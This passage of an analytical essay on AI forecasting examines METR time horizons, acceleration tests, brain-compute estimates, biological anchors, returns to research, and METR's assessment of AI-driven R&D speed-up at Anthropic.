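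If the best score rises from 150 to 164 in a year, the gain is therefore 9 per cent on one scale and about sevenfold on the other, and both figures are correct. The best unit for the replacement argument would be the share of human work that machines can do, which neither scale measures. Task length comes closer, as long as the tasks resemble real work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original suite combined three sets of tasks, because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. One set has 66 short steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems that most experts can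 make progress on in eight hours.

METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its success rates. With the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis, the curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also publishes the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

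GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete tasks that take about 4 minutes, according to Understanding AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon of any model at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By early March she thought her prediction was much too conservative.

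By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged suite described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to more than a year of progress at the recent pace. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

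In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the top of the range Cotra had considered likely for the end of the year.

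A horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can do a week of an employee's work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that its times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor, who doesn't know the project and needs longer than an experienced employee. On the other hand, emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that METR counts only the people who finished. If the slowest people gave up, the remaining times understate how long the tasks take.

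The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves working with others, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also criticises METR for taking its human times from a small, unrepresentative group. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 per cent success a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95 or 99 per cent.

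Some of these objections concern the level of the curve more than its slope. If every horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would be the same, and at one doubling every four months, models would close the gap in about 13 months. A bias that grows over time would be worse, because it would distort the slope. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers are deliberately training models for the kinds of work METR tests, so its results may not carry over to other work. The post also counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

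### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether capability had recently accelerated. The researchers used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. To each they fitted eight curves, where y is capability and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
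|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | It is constant for each kind of model, but may differ between reasoning and other models |
| Line with at most one bend | One line or two joined lines | It changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | It increases, but only logarithmically |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | It increases by the same amount each year |
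| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | It increases as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | It increases by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A more flexible curve will usually fit old data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated both steps.

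Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML showed none. Across those three, the best predictor was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. On the ECI, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. But several continuously accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the exact pattern of growth is unclear.

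This evidence supports a single speed-up better than a runaway acceleration. It also comes mainly from mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. That may be why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

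The simplest version of premise 3 doesn't easily explain the speed-up, because training compute didn't start growing faster at the same time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, cites earlier research that found compute and time horizons both growing three- to fourfold a year. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year. The post attributes the extra progress to reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of developers' compute and grew rapidly. That growth can't last, so the post predicted a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling doesn't show that slowdown yet.

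Some forecasters expect horizons to grow even faster than exponentially. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the reasoning: a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to continue for several months. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks still can't direct a project of a million lines of code. That is a good objection, because longer projects often require different skills as well as more persistence.

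When Anthropic released Mythos, the model seemed to represent six months of progress in two on the company's own index. Benjamin Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large training run that it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos's score on the index suggested it would reach 6 hours at 80 per cent success, and Todd proposed watching whether it did. By Naam's account, it reached 4 hours. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

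### The rising cost of the best results

Reasoning models also use more compute after training, because they work through a problem at length before answering. Toby Ord has argued that this extra inference has been the main source of recent gains. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that, if he is right, progress will soon fall back to its pace before 2024. More inference also makes each answer more expensive.

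The price of getting the same result from AI is falling fast. Genewein and colleagues cite research showing that the price of reaching a given score on reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks falls 13-fold a year on average. Todd estimates that AI can do an hour-long coding task for about 30 cents, compared with 30 dollars for a person. But he also reports that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models.

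OpenAI's researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, on a scale that few other employers could afford. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September post, reports that the median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. At that rate, 250 working days would come to 600,000 dollars. At the 90th percentile, daily use reached 23,000 dollars. These figures don't show how much the price of a single task has risen, since more than two thirds of the researchers now run at least four agents at once. But the researchers clearly value the agents highly, since the median respondent to a survey was willing to give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months.

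High prices may delay replacement by only a few years. Suppose a model can first do a task at a hundred times what a person would charge. If its price falls tenfold a year, it will match the person's price in two years. Genewein and colleagues expect computing costs alone to fall fourfold a year, and at that rate it would take a little over three years. They warn, though, that people may keep needing the newest and most expensive models in competitive fields such as cyber-defence, where a cheap old model is of little use against an attacker with a better one.

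### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that all these curves greatly overstate how much real work AI can do. He compares them with the success rates OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal tasks. By his estimate, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR's time horizons gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecast very fast progress, overestimated the lengths more than 100-fold.

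Naam blames the benchmarks, which must use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and so leave out much of the mess of ordinary work. METR's November results partly support him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

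OpenAI's own figures show rapid improvement but very uneven ability. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Such wide differences within one company's research department do not fit Moravec's landscape, where the water rises to the same height everywhere.

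Part of Naam's gap comes from comparing different things. METR's human times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. The full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

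OpenAI's measurements are also rougher than METR's. In its September post, the company said that it uses an AI classifier to judge whether a task succeeded, relies on estimates of human times, and leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that earlier data needed at least one human intervention.

If real work followed METR's trend, a hundredfold gap would close in 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at one every four months. Naam argues that real work isn't following the trend. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap is widening. Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, has used one of Naam's charts against people who extrapolate short timelines from such trends. But Naam's comparison covers only four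 months. At METR's pace the horizon would have doubled only about once in that time, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide much of that growth.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over seven months. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two ranges of task length (midpoints about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50 per cent success horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks. The 80 per cent horizon rises from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling about every 19 months. The 80 per cent figures are much less certain, because they lie far below the task lengths used for the fit, but they are consistent with Naam's findings on both the level and the slow growth.

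METR's own tests have shown a similar split. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 14 hours at a 50 per cent success rate but only 1 hour at 80 per cent. If every step of a task carried the same risk of failure, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one. Agents are therefore getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. At 19 months per doubling, a hundredfold gap would take more than ten years to close. Unreliability matters less in software, where people can often test the result and try again, than in work where mistakes do serious damage or are hard to detect.

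## The human brain as the finishing line

A growth curve for effective compute can't by itself show when machines will overtake people. A forecaster also has to say how much compute would be enough. Premise 4 sets the threshold at human ability, which isn't measured in FLOP, so Moravec, Kurzweil and many after them used the brain to convert it into an amount of compute. The brain is the only known system that can do everything people do, and anatomists can count its parts.

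The human level also mattered because they expected machines to go beyond it. Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American that machines that reach it will "necessarily soar past it". A machine can pass what it learns to billions of others, while a person who learns French can't copy that knowledge into someone else's head. That is a good reason to think machines wouldn't stop at the human level, but it doesn't help estimate how many FLOP they would need to reach it.

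### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second.

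Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and it played about as well as Garry Kasparov. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which fit his estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

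The retina is also a shaky starting point. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and examined such estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he notes that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and can signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though they may use more computation than necessary. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain could mean multiplying by anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, connections or energy use. The resulting estimates for the brain are 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second based on Moravec's retina figure,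 and 10^16 to 10^20 based on the neural networks.

### Counting connections

Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 a second for each connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a more careful version of this count. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons at connections called synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, at least as many as Kurzweil assumed. But Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach a synapse each second. Simple models need about 1 FLOP to represent the effect of each of these spikes, and he allows up to 100 in case reality is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Modelling whether each neuron spikes takes 100 to a million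 FLOP a second per neuron, and the total for the brain falls in the same range.

This range assumes that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals don't add much. Carlsmith finds that plausible, but not all the experts he consulted agreed, and one very detailed model of a neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP a second for the brain. Physics makes much higher figures hard to defend. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so the brain's roughly 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at body temperature. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP a second are required below 10 per cent. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough.

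He is careful to say "enough". In his analogy, someone who counts 100,000 bricks in an old bridge learns that 100,000 bricks are enough for such a bridge, but not how few a better design would need. The count also doesn't show how to build a bridge.

### Brains per data centre

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and the largest data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The table treats all operations as equivalent, which is crude.

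| Estimate | Operations a second | H100s per brain | Brains in the largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.01 | 150 million |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0.1 | 15 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 20 | 75,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Very detailed neuron model | 10^21 | 1 million | 1.5 |

Even the estimate in the last row leaves enough computing power to match one brain. Unless all these estimates are badly wrong, developers already have computers fast enough to run a program as capable as a person, if they knew how to write one.

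Moravec's 1998 forecast that a $1,000 computer would match his figure for the brain in the 2020s has held up fairly well. Carlsmith lists a 2020 price of about $10,000 for Nvidia's V100, which performs up to 10^14 operations a second, so the price had to fall only tenfold by the end of the decade. Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 did worse, because at the V100's price $1,000 bought about 10^13 operations a second, 2,000 times fewer than his figure for the brain. But the V100 did not give its buyers a human-level machine, so the accuracy of the hardware forecast mattered less than either man hoped.

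Both men knew that software was a separate problem. Machine learning made part of that problem measurable, because developers now produce software by training it. Training a model takes far more compute than running it. According to figures that Carlsmith cites, ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A forecaster who uses the brain as the finishing line therefore needs to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that matches it.

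### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to work this out in a 2020 report. She wanted to predict when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her procedure had five steps:

1. Choose several biological quantities, or "anchors", that might indicate how much compute the training would take. They include the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, and the cost of training a neural network comparable to the brain.
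2. Convert each anchor into FLOP for the algorithms of 2020, weight the anchors by plausibility, and combine them into one probability distribution.
3. Reduce the requirement over time as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much compute a developer could afford, from the price of compute and the willingness to spend.
5. Find the probability, for each year, that developers can afford the requirement.

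The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute.

Few people who accept the method still believe the date it produced. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces most of the error to step 3. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve about 30 per cent a year, while later estimates put the figure nearer 200 per cent. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that it needed to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. Since the forecast failed because of its growth rates, its failure is little evidence for or against the placement of the anchors.

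### Testing the lifetime anchor

One anchor, the computation a brain performs on the way to adulthood, has already been tested, because AI training runs have passed it. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to become a trained adult, the total is 10^24 operations. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of that figure. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate, or twenty times the figure, and Grok 4 took about 500 times. Carlsmith's full range for the brain would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26, and Grok 4 exceeds the top of that range.

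Neither model could do everything an adult can, so the anchor is wrong as a prediction that human-level AI arrives once training compute reaches a human lifetime's worth. Cotra herself gave it little weight. Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, and the lifetime figure leaves that out.

The test can also count in the method's favour. Before 2020, no AI system could hold a conversation, write a program and summarise a legal document. The first systems that could do all three passably appeared at about the scale of the lifetime anchor, when the biological estimate could have been ten orders of magnitude off. I think this is only weak evidence. On the fivefold trend, training compute grows from 10^22 to 10^26 in under six years, so almost anything that happened in AI during those years would have happened near the anchor.

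The more serious worry is that when an anchor fails, forecasters can say that the lifetime was the wrong quantity and move to a larger one, as they did when matching the brain's running speed wasn't enough. That earlier correction was justified, because training takes more computation than running. But the anchors are spread so widely that the method is compatible with nearly any evidence. The largest anchor, evolution, is so far beyond any planned training run that no result this decade could count against it.

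### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Chips and neurons obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He thinks the brain and a future AI will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows how either would use it.

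He thinks the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the available hardware. Since knowledge tends to accumulate, the amount needed keeps falling, and any estimate based on today's best method will probably be too high by the time someone can afford that much hardware. He is also confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons are slow and noisy, and a computer that can do a billion steps one after another can use methods that a brain limited to about a hundred steps a second can't.

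Cotra had tried to allow for growing knowledge in step 3 by assuming that compute requirements halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that a steady decline can't represent the invention of a new method. He calculated that Cotra's assumption made algorithms about fifty times as efficient in 2021 as in 2006. A programmer with 2006 methods and fifty times the compute could then have reproduced any AI system of 2021, which he found absurd. Later experiments support him on at least one of his examples. He calculated that, on Cotra's assumption, a network from before the Transformer should match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the older LSTM design needed 29 times as much compute as a Transformer, even at a much smaller scale.

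Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he wrote Open Philanthropy's lines himself, so it isn't a reliable guide to Cotra's position. In the passage Alexander quotes, she distinguishes steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. She writes that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She assumed slow progress because researchers can directly improve performance on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody has trained, and because such a system might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

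Her defenders add that the anchors can serve as an upper bound on the arrival date of transformative AI instead of a prediction. If training a brain-sized network would work, researchers will have transformative AI by the time they can afford that training, and a cheaper method could only bring the date forward. This is a better use of the anchors, though it still assumes that the expensive method would work.

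AI has improved since 2020 largely through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra expected, and Alexander finds no change of method large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky was right that a date in the 2050s was too late. He also identified a gap in the argument by comparing computation with energy use. An H100 with its cooling and other hardware draws 85 times as much power as a brain, for what may be the same number of operations. A brain runs on 20 watts, but engineers still need far more because their designs are worse. Similarly, 10^15 operations a second may be enough for a brain, but an inefficient program could need many more.

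### Today's chips in 1990

To separate the role of hardware from that of knowledge, suppose someone had given the AI programmers of 1990 today's largest data centre. By Moravec's figures, a single H100 would have been a billion times as fast as the machines that typically ran AI programs. If human-level AI required only hardware, the programmers should have had it as soon as they learned to use the data centre.

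They would certainly have had world-class chess programs sooner, because they already knew how to search through moves. They also had backpropagation, the procedure developers still use to train neural networks. But the LSTM was seven years away and the Transformer twenty-seven, and there was no public web to supply trillions of words of text.

Suppose the programmers also receive the LSTM and a modern collection of text. Running the data centre for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation would give them about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. If the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found continued to that scale, the older methods would need about 10,000 times as much compute as modern ones. The result would match a modern model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This is a very long extrapolation, and it is too favourable to the LSTM, which reads text piece by piece and would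 leave many of the chips idle. Still, it suggests that enough compute can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge, though very inefficiently. Without the text, the programmers would have very little to train a model on.

Faster hardware would also have helped the programmers of 1990 find the missing ideas, since they could have tested a thousand designs in the time one used to take. Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed a similar case in an exchange published as a commentary on Moravec's article. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec held that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time. He may have been right about the 1990s, but nobody can say whether the programmers of 1990 would have invented the Transformer in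 three years or in twenty, so anyone who forecasts from hardware alone has to assume an answer.

### Parameters and synapses

People often compare a model's parameters with the brain's synapses, because both store what a network has learned as the strengths of its connections. The brain has about 570 to 5,700 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

This is hard to interpret because model size is a poor guide to ability even among models, as the comparison of GPT-3 with the much smaller gpt-oss-20b showed. Neuron count is a poor guide among animals too. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Parameters and synapses also differ in how often they are used. In an ordinary language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, whereas Carlsmith estimates that a typical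 synapse receives a spike once every one to ten seconds.

But counting operations alone leaves out memory. Moravec allowed one byte of memory per synapse, or 10^14 bytes for the brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing a brain would take 1,250 of them, even though one may be fast enough to run it. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that ran into this limit. Storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had available, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

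The compute needed to train a model comparable to the brain depends heavily on how many synapses one parameter can replace. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes about 120 × N² FLOP. If one parameter can do the work of a hundred synapses, a model with 10^12 parameters would match the brain's 10^14 synapses, and training it would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. If every synapse needs its own parameter, training would take about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, six times the largest run that Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. No experiment has settled which ratio is right, or whether a fixed ratio exists.

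### A line that differs from task to task

Moravec's own landscape of lowlands and peaks suggests that the level a machine must reach to match humans varies by task, yet all these estimates assume a single level. He estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than one instruction a second. By that measure, the first electronic computers were already superhuman, decades before any machine could walk across a cluttered room.

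Current models are uneven in a similar way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes a test based on a standard theory of human intelligence. The test compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100 per cent in early 2029.

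The models had serious deficits in basic areas such as long-term memory. These deficits are the most important part of the result, but the average hides them. If the ten domains count equally, a system could score 90 per cent while remembering nothing from one day to the next. More compute might raise the average for years by improving what the models already do well. Sarma and colleagues allow that abilities may stay "jagged" instead of evening out into general competence.

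If every ability keeps improving with compute, believers in the original argument can rightly say that uneven progress only delays the point at which machines match humans at everything. But some abilities may depend on a missing idea, as long-term memory perhaps does, or on data that nobody has collected. How much an ability matters also depends on what people want the machine to do. A system that assists a radiologist doesn't need to tie shoelaces, but one that runs a company for ten years needs long-term memory. "Human level" is therefore a different threshold for each task, and machines have been passing those thresholds one by one since the 1940s.

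## When AI speeds up AI research

The unevenness of machine abilities would matter less if machines became good at improving AI. Computing power and algorithms have grown exponentially because people kept adding money and effort. If AI does a growing share of that work, the growth rate itself can rise, and a forecaster who extends the old exponential will predict the crossing too late. This is the second half of premise 5. It depends less on spending than any other part of the argument, because algorithms can in principle keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

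Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", because it would take over designing its successors. Researchers now discuss a version of his intelligence explosion that starts earlier, when AI systems write code and run experiments for human researchers. They call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Good left out how hard each further improvement would be. Machines could be better than people at designing machines, and the gains could still shrink with each generation.

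### Research effort against harder ideas

Economists who study innovation have a simple model for this. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research effort per year. In suitable units, A grows at the yearly rate

g = R / A^β

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage gain. If β is 1, every doubling of A doubles the effort needed for the same percentage gain.

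While people supply the effort, R grows because companies hire researchers and buy chips for their experiments. If R grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at 1/β times that of R. The ratio r = 1/β, called the return to research, is the number of times A doubles each time R doubles. A grows exponentially whether r is high or low, so a long record of exponential progress is not evidence that r is high.

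If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1 − β). When r is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, so growth speeds up. When r equals 1, effort and difficulty rise at the same rate, so growth stays exponential. When r is below 1, growth slows, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

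The table starts each case at a rate of one doubling a year.

| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 35 months | 69 months | 138 months | 1,400 years |

Growth with r = 2 is hyperbolic. Unlike in exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, which is just under three years in this example. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the growth must level off at some point, but we can't tell from the formula whether that happens after a tenfold gain or a millionfold one.

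A hyperbola is also hard to tell apart from an exponential early on. After one year, A is 2.3 times its starting value on the hyperbola with r = 2, and 2 times on the exponential. Researchers' estimates of the yearly pace of algorithmic progress differ by far more than this.

Much depends on the value of r. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

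### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

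Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its researchers.

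Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, which would have steepened its own curve more than the frontier's.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by adding the newer models.

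With so few points, more than one curve fits. A forum user redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a sudden jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the scores quite well. A jump could come from a single cause, such as a larger model, so it would be weaker evidence of feedback than a steeper slope. But this curve also has a steeper slope after the jump.

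METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that a computer can easily check, which may exaggerate the improvement in useful work. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the baseline too low and the speed-up too large.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, so they have to take METR's word for much of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he offered the plausible reason that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

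METR has some credibility. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also disclosed that its team disagreed on some points.

The access made a difference in at least one case. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "about 2" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's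 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean that the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and would have risen to about 1.2 without AI's extra help.

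Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than that. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its May review of an earlier risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, how coarse its questions were and how they were framed, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

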